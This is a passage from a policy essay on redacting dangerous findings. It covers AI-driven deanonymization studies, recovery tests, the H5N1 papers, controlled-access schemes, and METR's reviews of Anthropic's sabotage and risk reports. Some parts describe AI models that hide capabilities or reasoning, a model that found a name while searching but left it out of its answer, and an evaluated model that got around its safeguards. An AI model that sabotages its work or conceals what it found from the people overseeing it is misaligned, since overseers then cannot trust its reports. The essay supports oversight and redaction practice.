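Outsiders trying to work out the details knew which system was affected and that the problem was serious enough for competing companies to act together. Kaminsky had also found a new way to use a very old weakness, so an expert could start from what was already known. Readers of the Smyth Report had a similar advantage because they knew for certain that a bomb was possible.

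Flake argued that the silence had never given anyone extra time, because criminals could work out the flaw just as he had. In *Major DNS flaw revealed* (Nichols, 2008), he says it only gave people "a warm and fuzzy feeling". He was right about attackers as skilled as he was, but less skilled ones may have needed his post, and every day before it gave companies time to install the fix. Flake's guess also left something for Kaminsky to reveal. MIT Technology Review (2008) reports that Kaminsky's talk showed how attackers could use the flaw to get into e-mail accounts, and that he was relieved nobody had publicly discussed all the implications earlier.

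Matasano's mistake is easier to prevent than Flake's guess. The guess was one theory among others until an insider confirmed it. Everyone who has seen a full version should agree beforehand not to comment on any guess, even a wrong one, because if they deny the wrong guesses, their silence about the right one will confirm it.

### What AI models can infer

Older judgements about what outsiders could deduce depended partly on how much work the deduction would take. RAND's ratings, for instance, reflected how hard a fact was to find elsewhere. AI models that can search the web do much of that work quickly.

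The best evidence concerns people's identities. In 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model with web search to identify the speakers in 6 of 24 interviews that mentioned specific research projects. Another team identified 9 of 33 scientists.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later checked all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They had no list of the true identities, so they could not tell how many people they had missed or got wrong. To measure this, they wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people whose names they knew. They tested 15 configurations of AI models, most of which could make up to ten web searches per interview. The best five identified between 47 and 48.3 per cent of the speakers, in an average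 of 41 to 258 seconds. Without searching, three models identified between 15 and 28 per cent from what they had learned in training.

The difference between 3.4 and 48 per cent is largely due to who was in the sample. Everyone behind the artificial interviews had disclosed their identity online and had a web page containing facts about them. The higher figure therefore shows what happens when the answer is on the web, and is a poor guide to what would happen with a typical person.

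Wen and Li also compared ways of protecting the text, using 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. That selection makes the percentages high, so the differences between them matter more than their level.

| Change to the interviews | Share of characters changed | Average share of speakers identified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redactions | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names of organisations, places and so on masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
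| Names masked and text reworded | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages removed that a specially trained model had flagged as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Identifying facts replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking names, the usual method, worked worst. At least one model could still identify the speaker in 85.3 per cent of the masked interviews from ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a period of time. Wen and Li got much better results by training a small AI model on records of attacks on other interviews, then removing the passages it flagged as identifying. Using false facts worked about as well, but a technical report cannot do that without misleading its readers.

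Other results are more encouraging. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model recovered only 1.53 per cent of the personal details that had been replaced with labelled blanks in messages. This task differs from identifying a person, which a model can do without recovering every missing detail. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) presents a rewriting method that kept 72.0 to 76.1 per cent of the text's usefulness. It led to fewer identifications than any rival method except those based on differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise.

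None of these studies tested technical secrets, but they suggest which ones are at risk. In Wen and Li's experiment, models succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time once the right name appeared in their search results. The main difficulty was getting it to appear. A company in a penalty notice has left traces on the web that a search can find, but the steps for exploiting an unreported flaw have not. To recover those steps, a model would have to rediscover the flaw. Judgements that a fact is safe because it is scattered or obscure have therefore become the least reliable.

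Judgements about whether removed details can be worked out will continue to become outdated as models improve. With names masked, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 26.6 per cent of the 143 speakers when it could search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79.0 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. This comparison somewhat overstates the pace of improvement because the older model is small, but an organisation should still date its judgements and reassess them before each release.

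### A recovery test

An organisation can replace some of this guesswork with a test.

1. It lists the withheld items and defines what would count as recovering each one. For a name this might be a short list that includes the right answer, and for a method, enough detail to repeat it.
2. It hires an outside expert who has not seen the full version and is about as skilled as a realistic attacker.
3. It gives the expert the exact file it plans to publish. The expert may also use anything public, including the organisation's earlier documents, and several current AI models.
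4. The expert works for a fixed time, such as five days, and records each answer with the reasons for it and a level of confidence.
5. Someone with the full version marks the answers. If the expert has recovered too much, the organisation revises the report and a new expert repeats the test.

The organisation should decide before the test begins how much recovered detail is too much. Counting the recovered details is not enough, because one attack method matters more than five scores. The organisation should also allow for lucky guesses, since an expert guessing a score between zero and four will be right one time in five without any evidence.

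A second expert can attempt the same list without seeing the public version. If both experts recover the same product name, the report did not reveal it, and cutting more of the report would only harm readers. The organisation can use this comparison to measure how much publication helps someone work out the removed details.

A recovery test that uses AI models can understate the risk, because a model may find a removed detail but leave it out of its answer. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, the average success rate fell to 21.6 per cent, but in 37 per cent of the responses that withheld a name, the model had found it while searching. Someone marking a recovery test should therefore read the search records as well as the answers. The test should also use several models, since one may find a detail that another misses.

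The test is most useful for finding leaks, and a clean result cannot show that there are none. If an expert recovers none of ten items, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, even if the items are independent. An attacker with more time may also recover details that an expert missed in five days.

### Testing the invented report

Suppose the evaluator had merged its results for industrial control systems and network intrusion after all, and published only the combined score of 5 out of 14. On its own, that score hides the industrial-control result well. But a month earlier the developer had announced that its model solved 2 of the 10 network-intrusion tasks. The expert subtracts one result from the other:

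5 − 2 = 3 solved, and 14 − 10 = 4 tasks

A reader with both documents can work out the result of three out of four that the merged score was meant to hide, though neither document reveals it alone. To catch this, the evaluator needs a list of every figure that it or the developer has already published about the same tests.

Making the merged score less precise would not help unless the evaluator did the same to the report's main result, the total of 37. If the evaluator said that the model solved "four to six" of the 14 tasks, readers could still subtract the other three categories from the total and get exactly five. This is another reason to publish the three out of four openly, as the evaluator decided to do.

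The evaluator then tests its actual public version. It decides not to publish if the product's name, the steps or the way around the safeguards is recovered, but it can tolerate one recovery among the other items.

| Withheld item | What counts as recovery | First test | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the flawed product | A list of ten or fewer that includes it | Recovered | Not recovered |
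| Steps that set off the flaw | Enough detail to repeat it | Not recovered | Not recovered |
| Way around the safeguards | A description that matches the original | Not recovered | Not recovered |
| Kind of flaw | The correct family of errors | Not recovered | Not recovered |
| Products tested | More than half of the names | Not recovered | Not recovered |
| Results by make of controller | The make on which the model failed | Not recovered | Not recovered |

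The first expert found an old job advertisement in which the evaluator listed about 40 products in its laboratory. A published transcript of a routine task contained an error message that only one of those products generates. The evaluator had checked the transcript for attack steps, and it contained none.

The evaluator cannot withdraw every copy of the advertisement, so it removes the error message and labels the cut. A second expert also finds the 40 products but cannot narrow them down. The redaction passes the test, although a well-equipped attacker could still search 40 products for a flaw. The evaluator therefore warns the manufacturer, which can prepare temporary protection in case someone finds the flaw before the repair is ready.

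## Giving the full version to people who need it

The manufacturer in the invented example cannot repair its product using the public version, which leaves out the description of the flaw. An organisation that removes a useful detail needs a private way to deliver it to the people who need it. In 2011 the US government asked two journals to cut details from two influenza papers before it had a way to share those details privately.

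### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each wrote a paper about altered H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread among people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals.

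The government asked NSABB, its biosecurity advisory board, to review both papers. In 2005 the board had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic virus. This time it unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice, announced on 20 December 2011, was not binding, according to official statements reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need.

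According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Venues or Modes of Communication* (2012), the journals' editors would consider a redacted version only if flu researchers and the laboratories that watch for new strains could get the full version. Those laboratories could use the details to look for similar changes in viruses from birds and people. In January the researchers paused their work for 60 days, and the journals held the papers back.

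### Why the World Health Organization rejected redaction

The World Health Organization (WHO) called a meeting of 22 people in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under strict security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers, then discussed who should be able to see the missing details, which organisation would control access, how it could send them securely and whether they would stay confidential.

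The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. Some participants doubted that it would hide much, because the researchers had used widely known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. If they were right, even a perfect system for sharing the details would not have stopped a capable attacker from working them out.

Another objection was that nobody could quickly build a system that reached laboratories in many countries, complied with national and international law, and kept the details confidential. CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, reported in *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) that US and Dutch export rules were among the obstacles. The WHO group preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and a plan to explain the research to the public.

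The number of recipients makes confidentiality harder. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of leaking a document in a year, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the full version, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and about 87 per cent with 200. Real recipients differ in how careful they are, but secrecy would have been much harder to maintain across a worldwide network of flu laboratories than within a single company's repair team.

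### The board changes its advice

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers. Its members heard new clarifications from the authors, unpublished evidence about the virus in nature, and a classified security briefing. They also asked about the promised system for sharing the details, and officials said they were still looking for one.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

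| Issue | Majority | Minority, on Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in the near future | The data were "not immediately enabling", and the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | The data were "immediately and directly enabling", and the altered viruses seemed to be both |
| Watching for new strains | The details could improve monitoring and vaccine planning | Viruses in nature might evolve differently, so the details could distract from more important changes |
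| International cooperation | Withholding useful health information could damage the cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publication were unlikely to come soon |

The two sides had read the same paper and questioned the same author. They largely agreed on what would make a detail too dangerous to publish, but disagreed about whether Fouchier's results met that standard. NSABB later acknowledged that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

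The majority said it changed its advice because of the papers' contents and the value of sharing them. It did not cite the lack of a secure channel for the full versions. The contents clearly mattered, since even the six dissenters supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, which they considered less dangerous because he had used less virulent strains. But the journals would not publish redacted papers without such a channel, so the realistic choices were to publish the details or withhold the papers. Nobody can know how the twelve would have voted if a secure channel had existed.

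One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the advice reversed. CIDRAP reports no independent evidence for the charge. Osterholm also wrote that the decision "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", because Fouchier had told the board about a further result that was not in the paper. The board advised Fouchier not to add information that would help someone make a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air.

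Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice. The Dutch government separately reviewed Fouchier's work. Both journals had published by the end of June 2012.

That November, NSABB listed four features that might justify restricting a future H5N1 paper:

- The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals.
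- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing, scarce or unreliable.
- Misuse would require little further information and only readily available skills, equipment and materials.

NSABB did not decide whether a paper had to have all four features, and thought that one could sometimes be decisive. The list also applies to the flaw in the invented report. An attack could affect 200 industrial sites immediately, no repair exists, and the full description with working code would leave an attacker little to do. A repair would remove the third feature, and the board suggested that some findings could wait until countermeasures were widely available.

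Both sides of the March vote urged the government to create a channel for giving full papers to people who need them in future cases. By November the only options were still to publish a paper openly or to restrict it severely, for example by classifying it. The government had started to design a channel only when two finished papers already needed one, and four months was too short to settle the legal and practical problems. Any organisation that expects to redact reports should arrange private access beforehand.

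### Access to energy documents and health data

FERC, the US energy regulator, has run such a channel since 2003. After the attacks of September 2001, it took documents out of its online library if they were likely to contain detailed specifications of critical infrastructure, and told the public to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. FERC created the channel because that law typically exempts such details from release, so people with a legitimate need for them could be refused.

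The protected category is now called critical energy/electric infrastructure information. FERC defines it as specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information. A general description of a project doesn't fit this definition, so it can stay public. To see protected material, a person submits a form and signs a non-disclosure agreement.

Under *Delegations to the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) Coordinator*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, an official called the coordinator decides each request, considering whether the requester needs the information and is able and willing to protect it. The coordinator can also lift the protection once nobody could use the information to damage the energy system, which allows the restricted collection to shrink.

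The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, uses a similar process for sensitive research data. At ImmPort, an archive of immunology data, researchers log in with an account that requires proof of identity. They state their institution and how they plan to use the data, and sign a data use agreement. A committee of federal employees then decides whether to grant access. According to the University of Southern California's guidance, *NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026), users of all 43 NIH repositories with controlled access must also meet a federal security standard with more than 110 requirements before downloading data.

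### The 2025 paper on DNA screening

A more recent biology paper shows how a journal can combine open publication with controlled access. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The Paraphrase Project, a Microsoft-led study, tested whether freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so the software would miss them. The tools could, so the researchers worked with four DNA companies to develop fixes.

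Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers worked confidentially with companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use. They also asked government agencies and other experts how much to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could repeat the work, while others wanted more restraint.

*Science* published the paper in October 2025. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the paper's sensitive data and code. IBBIS sorts this material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved users sign an agreement that suits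 the material and includes a promise not to disclose it.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. IBBIS had an easier task than the US government did in 2012. The DNA companies already had the repairs, so the restricted material mainly serves scientists who want to check or extend the research, and they can wait for a committee to decide. Flu laboratories in dozens of countries might have needed the H5N1 details immediately. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the paper, wrote the company's account, which gives no figures for requests, refusals or leaks. The arrangement is well designed, but it is not yet clear how well it keeps the material secret or how fairly it treats applicants.

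### Choices in designing access

| | FERC | ImmPort | IBBIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | People with a legitimate need, including journalists | Researchers | Researchers |
| What they must show | Need, and ability and willingness to protect the information | Identity, institution and intended use | Identity, affiliation and intended use |
| Who decides | FERC's coordinator | A committee of federal employees | A committee of biosecurity experts |
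| What they sign | Non-disclosure agreement | Data use agreement | Usage agreement with non-disclosure terms |

A job title is a poor test of eligibility. A rule that admits only university staff is easy to apply, but it excludes independent security researchers and engineers who run waterworks. FERC asks whether applicants need the information and can protect it, which is harder to judge but more relevant. Sharing across borders takes more planning because export rules may apply, as they did in the H5N1 case.

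The requirements can also increase with the danger. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* describes seven levels of access to research data, each with more conditions than the one before. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative applies the same idea to software and asks providers to balance security against equitable access. Strict conditions on low-risk material would exclude small laboratories for little benefit.

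A reviewer can compare an applicant's stated purpose with their past work to help judge their intentions, which an identity check reveals little about. The stated purpose also shows how much of the full version the applicant needs. For example, a company that wants to repair one product does not need its competitors' test results. Journalists are a special case because they usually request information in order to publish it, and FERC has a separate *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information Media Non-Disclosure Agreement* for them.

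Logs record who opened which file and when. They can expose misuse and help trace a leak until a recipient downloads a file, after which the owner can no longer see who reads it. A supervised reading room or a view-only screen gives the owner more control and works well for someone who needs to read a description, but not for an evaluator who has to run and modify software.

Agreements also need to cover onward sharing. In 2008, FERC let an organisation apply on behalf of its employees, but everyone who would have access had to sign the agreement. This is sensible because the probability of a leak depends on how many people see a document rather than how many organisations they work for. FERC's non-disclosure terms also cover careless handling, for example by banning portable storage devices that have no identifiable owner. Anyone who knowingly signs a false agreement may face prosecution.

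If a recipient is a public body, others may be able to obtain the document under freedom of information law. FERC's material is typically exempt, but a private organisation should not assume that its own report is too. Before sending anything, it should ask the recipient which exemption applies. If the answer is unclear, officials can read the sensitive pages on the organisation's premises without taking a copy, although their notes might still become public records.

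Somebody also has to pay for storage, checks and reviewers for as long as the material stays sensitive. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment for this purpose, and the agreement provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. NIH users pay some of the costs themselves, and USC advises researchers to include such costs in their grant proposals. User fees are easier to set up than an endowment, but they favour wealthy institutions.

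People on both sides of a decision need a way to challenge it. A rule beside the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) protects companies whose confidential documents FERC decides to release. FERC must tell the company a few days beforehand and explain why it rejected the objections. An applicant who is refused access should get similar protection, with written reasons and a review by someone who did not make the original decision. Microsoft's account of the IBBIS arrangement does not describe an appeal process.

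### What an outside AI evaluator needs

To check a report on an AI model, a second evaluator may need access to the model as well as the documents, and the developer controls that access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. It combines these into three access levels.

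| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Ask it questions, read its reasoning and test a version trained without refusals | Also train it on new data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also inspect and change its internal calculations |
| Information | Outline of the training data, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Also detailed test methods and settings | Also full internal reports, transcripts and safety datasets |
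| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Very large gains, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The 20 days come from a European code of practice for AI developers. Evaluations have often been much shorter. For example, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but usually cannot build new ones or repeat those that failed, so hundreds of pages about the model would not help much.

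More access can also do harm. An evaluator who can switch off safeguards could misuse the model or leak a way around the safeguards, and one who works for several developers might reveal one's secrets to another. *Expanding External Access* suggests precautions common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every action, and access to only the information each person needs. Evaluators can also work through an interface that leaves the model on the developer's computers.

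The levels help describe an arrangement, but an evaluator should choose access based on the question it wants to answer. Suppose a second evaluator wants to check that the invented model solved 37 of 60 tasks. It needs the same version of the model with the same safeguards, the original tasks and tools, and the transcripts. Most of the model access it needs is at level 1, and the taxonomy allows developers to mix levels. The internal calculations at level 3 would not help it confirm the score, though they might show whether the model had hidden abilities that the test missed.

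The second evaluator could not check the results without permission from both the first evaluator, which holds the tools, and the developer, which holds the unreleased model. The first evaluator's contract should therefore require the developer to keep the tested version available to an agreed outside group for a fixed period, such as a year.

### Who receives what from the invented report

The evaluator can now divide the withheld material among the people who need it.

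| Recipient | What it receives | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the flawed product | Full description, working code and the relevant transcript | Sent on day 0, for the repair team only |
| AI developer | The way around its safeguards, all scores and most transcripts | Staff who work on the safeguards see the way around them |
| Each maker of industrial controllers | The result for its own product | No results for other makers |
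| Regulator | All scores, results by make of controller and a description of the tools | Officials read the results by make on the evaluator's premises |
| Two other evaluators | The tools, the tasks and transcripts without the unrepaired flaw | Named staff, for one year, with a ban on onward sharing |
| One outside reviewer | Everything | Supervised reading, with no copies |

The regulator does not need the steps for exploiting the flaw, and the other evaluators can check the overall method without them. The evaluator relies on one outside reviewer, who reads the full report, to confirm that the flaw is real. METR, an AI evaluator, has similarly read unredacted versions of some developers' reports.

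This choice follows from the earlier formulas. Publishing the method would cause an expected $10 million in harm a year. If the reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it within a year, giving them access adds at most $100,000 to the expected harm. Giving access to five people at another laboratory, each with the same chance of leaking it, would add at most $490,000, with little extra benefit once the reviewer has confirmed the finding.

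The developer may already have the transcript that describes the flaw, because the evaluator tested the model on the developer's computers. In that case, leaving the transcript out of the package wouldn't keep it from the developer. Before testing starts, the evaluator should find out what the developer records, who can read it and when the developer will delete it.

The people who run the 200 exposed sites have a strong claim to know about the flaw, but a private warning to all of them would probably leak. If one person at each site receives the warning and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak in that year is again 87 per cent. The site operators also cannot repair the product themselves. The evaluator therefore relies on the manufacturer to send temporary protection to every site if attackers find the flaw early.

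The evaluator gives private access to the description until publishing it. Each year the evaluator reconsiders whether the tools still need protection, since other engineers may have built equivalents. It also names another organisation to hold the files and handle requests if the evaluator closes.

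## Who makes the cuts and who checks them

The people who know enough to make good cuts often benefit from them, so someone else needs to check that the cuts are fair. The outside reviewer in the invented example can do this because they read the full report, mainly to confirm that the unrepaired flaw is real.

A developer that tests its own model knows better than anyone which prompts produced the most dangerous results and which safeguards failed, but its customers, investors and regulators might react badly to those facts. An independent evaluator has less reason to protect the model's reputation, but it may want to protect its own methods, and it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It does receive model access and tokens (the units in which developers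 measure use) from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

These interests matter even if everyone is honest, because many cuts are close calls and someone who could lose from publication will tend to decide those in favour of removal.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author decides | The author knows the material, and nobody else has to see it | Readers cannot tell a security cut from a self-serving one | A mapping agency editing its own data |
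| The tested party approves | It recognises its own secrets and can correct mistakes | It can remove a bad result | Anthropic's right to veto METR's review of March 2026 |
| An outside reviewer sees both versions | Readers get a second opinion on the missing text | The reviewer can usually object but not overrule | METR's review of Anthropic's cuts in October 2025 |
| A regulator decides | It can apply one rule to every company | It may lack expertise or want to protect its own record | FERC's decisions on naming power companies |

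Letting the author decide what to cut is quick and creates the fewest chances of a leak. It works well when the author has nothing to lose from the findings, as with most maps. Even Henry Smyth had a second person check his draft of the Smyth Report.

A company whose model is tested has a fair claim to see the report before publication, because the evaluator may not realise that an ordinary-looking detail about the model's training would be valuable to a competitor. But the company needs only the right to remove confidential facts. If it can also approve the conclusions or block the whole report, readers have little reason to trust a favourable result.

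An outside reviewer can usually only publish an opinion, so the review's usefulness depends on what the reviewer is allowed to say. Giving the reviewer the full version also creates another place from which it could leak. In August 2026, METR reported two security incidents in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

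A regulator can demand the full version, and some laws now require developers to justify their cuts, so officials can check the reasons given. But regulators also have reputations to protect. Critics suspected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, of hiding mock-attack results to avoid bad press.

Organisations can combine these arrangements. When METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports, Anthropic made the cuts, METR compared the cut and uncut versions, and Anthropic then checked METR's review before publication. Anthropic therefore had some control over the text of a review that was supposed to be a check on its own work.

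### METR's first review of Anthropic's cuts

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) covers the risk that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It presented the report as practice for possible future duties under its safety policy, and released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

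Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft on 20 August, with its proposed cuts and replacement text. It asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts without revealing the removed material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Relatively little, and it marked every cut in place |
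| Justification | Does METR agree with the published reasons? | Yes |
| Balance | Do the cuts weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes |
| Materiality | Do any cuts matter to METR's disagreements with the report, or to its view of the claims? | Only those about differences between models |

Anthropic removed technical details about how it filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of its internal research. It said it did this to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the removed passages fit those categories and that publishing them would plausibly help competitors. It thought each disclosure would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm.

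METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut. This is useful because labels show readers where text is missing, but only someone with both versions can check whether the author also removed text without labeling it.

The material cuts concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed this information to judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the report's conclusion also covered Opus 4.1. METR recommended summarizing it, so the final report says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The report also gives some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. METR thought it was right to leave out the rest.

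Readers of the summary learn what kind of evidence supports the conclusion and that an outsider has seen it, but not how large the increase was. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so on that point readers have to trust Anthropic's calculation as well as METR's judgement.

A reviewer who compares the full and redacted versions can tell what the author removed, but not whether the full version is true. METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a capability. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR published its questions but could not publish the answers.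 It also arranged to interview staff who had not seen those answers, but had completed only one interview by publication.

METR's own review then went through Anthropic's publication check under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR had an informal understanding that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. The published review contains three significant and nine minor criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning, so METR was evidently free to disagree. METR's finding that the cuts were reasonable is credible, but it is one organisation's opinion and depended partly on goodwill.

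### How the reviews changed in 2026

| Published | What METR examined | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Changes to METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Redact and veto | One minor point reworded |
| May | Section on automated research in the February risk report | Redact and veto | No redactions |
| October | Section on misalignment in the August risk report | Redact and veto | No redactions |
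| November | Anthropic's research speed, and the section on automated research in the August risk report | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence on research speed |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the March review, uses the same four criteria. Anthropic had explained each of its five cuts in a footnote, labelling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR observed that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR would also have described the safety cut as protecting "public safety and operational security". These small corrections distinguish danger to the public from danger to the company's own operations, which readers cannot do for themselves.

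METR found that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not greatly improve public understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redactions did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

By then Anthropic had an explicit right to veto the whole review, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot. METR could say whether Anthropic had made any redactions, and it disclosed that it had reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. It said it wanted to limit future publication checks to redactions.

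Anthropic also revised its report in response to METR's criticisms. METR (2026) published one review of the version from 11 February and another of the version from 3 March, with a list of the differences. The later review has two fewer significant criticisms and six fewer minor ones. If METR had published only the later review, readers would not have known how much the outside check had changed. When METR did the same in May, it recommended that readers use the original review.

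### Evidence that never reached the report

A developer can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the full version. In March, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR softened or dropped some criticisms because of these answers and marked where it had done so, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have put that information in the report.

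The gap was wider in May, when METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comment on. The section still relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring of research progress and a staff survey. METR again did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude this evidence.

The survey asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 per cent.

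METR also learned that one of the 16 participants had never directly put the chance below 50 per cent. Five had initially chosen a higher probability, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Four then gave the lower answer, but the fifth did not directly answer the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no. METR proposed saying that 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

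The summary was wrong about one person and did not show how wide the lowest band was. There was no blacked-out text to alert readers to either problem. A reviewer should therefore check summaries and totals against the underlying results, as well as read the passages the author has openly removed.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the section, including its own tests and months of public use of the model. It thought the evidence Anthropic had presented was not enough to establish the conclusion. Reviewers need to be able to distinguish between agreeing with a conclusion and accepting the argument for it, because if METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would have assumed that the published argument was sound.

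### The large cuts of November 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) led to two reviews on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after the company's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

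For the other review, METR spent months examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It received extensive internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's description of these terms does not mention a veto.

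Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

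The company told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also be "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

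The argument is plausible but unusually hard to test. Most security cuts keep a detail from someone who wants to attack a company's customers or the public. Here the people who might misuse the detail are Anthropic's competitors, so the cut protects both the public and Anthropic's business. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which gave it more reason than usual to guard an advantage. A reviewer could apply the uniqueness test by asking how much of the missing information other leading developers already know.

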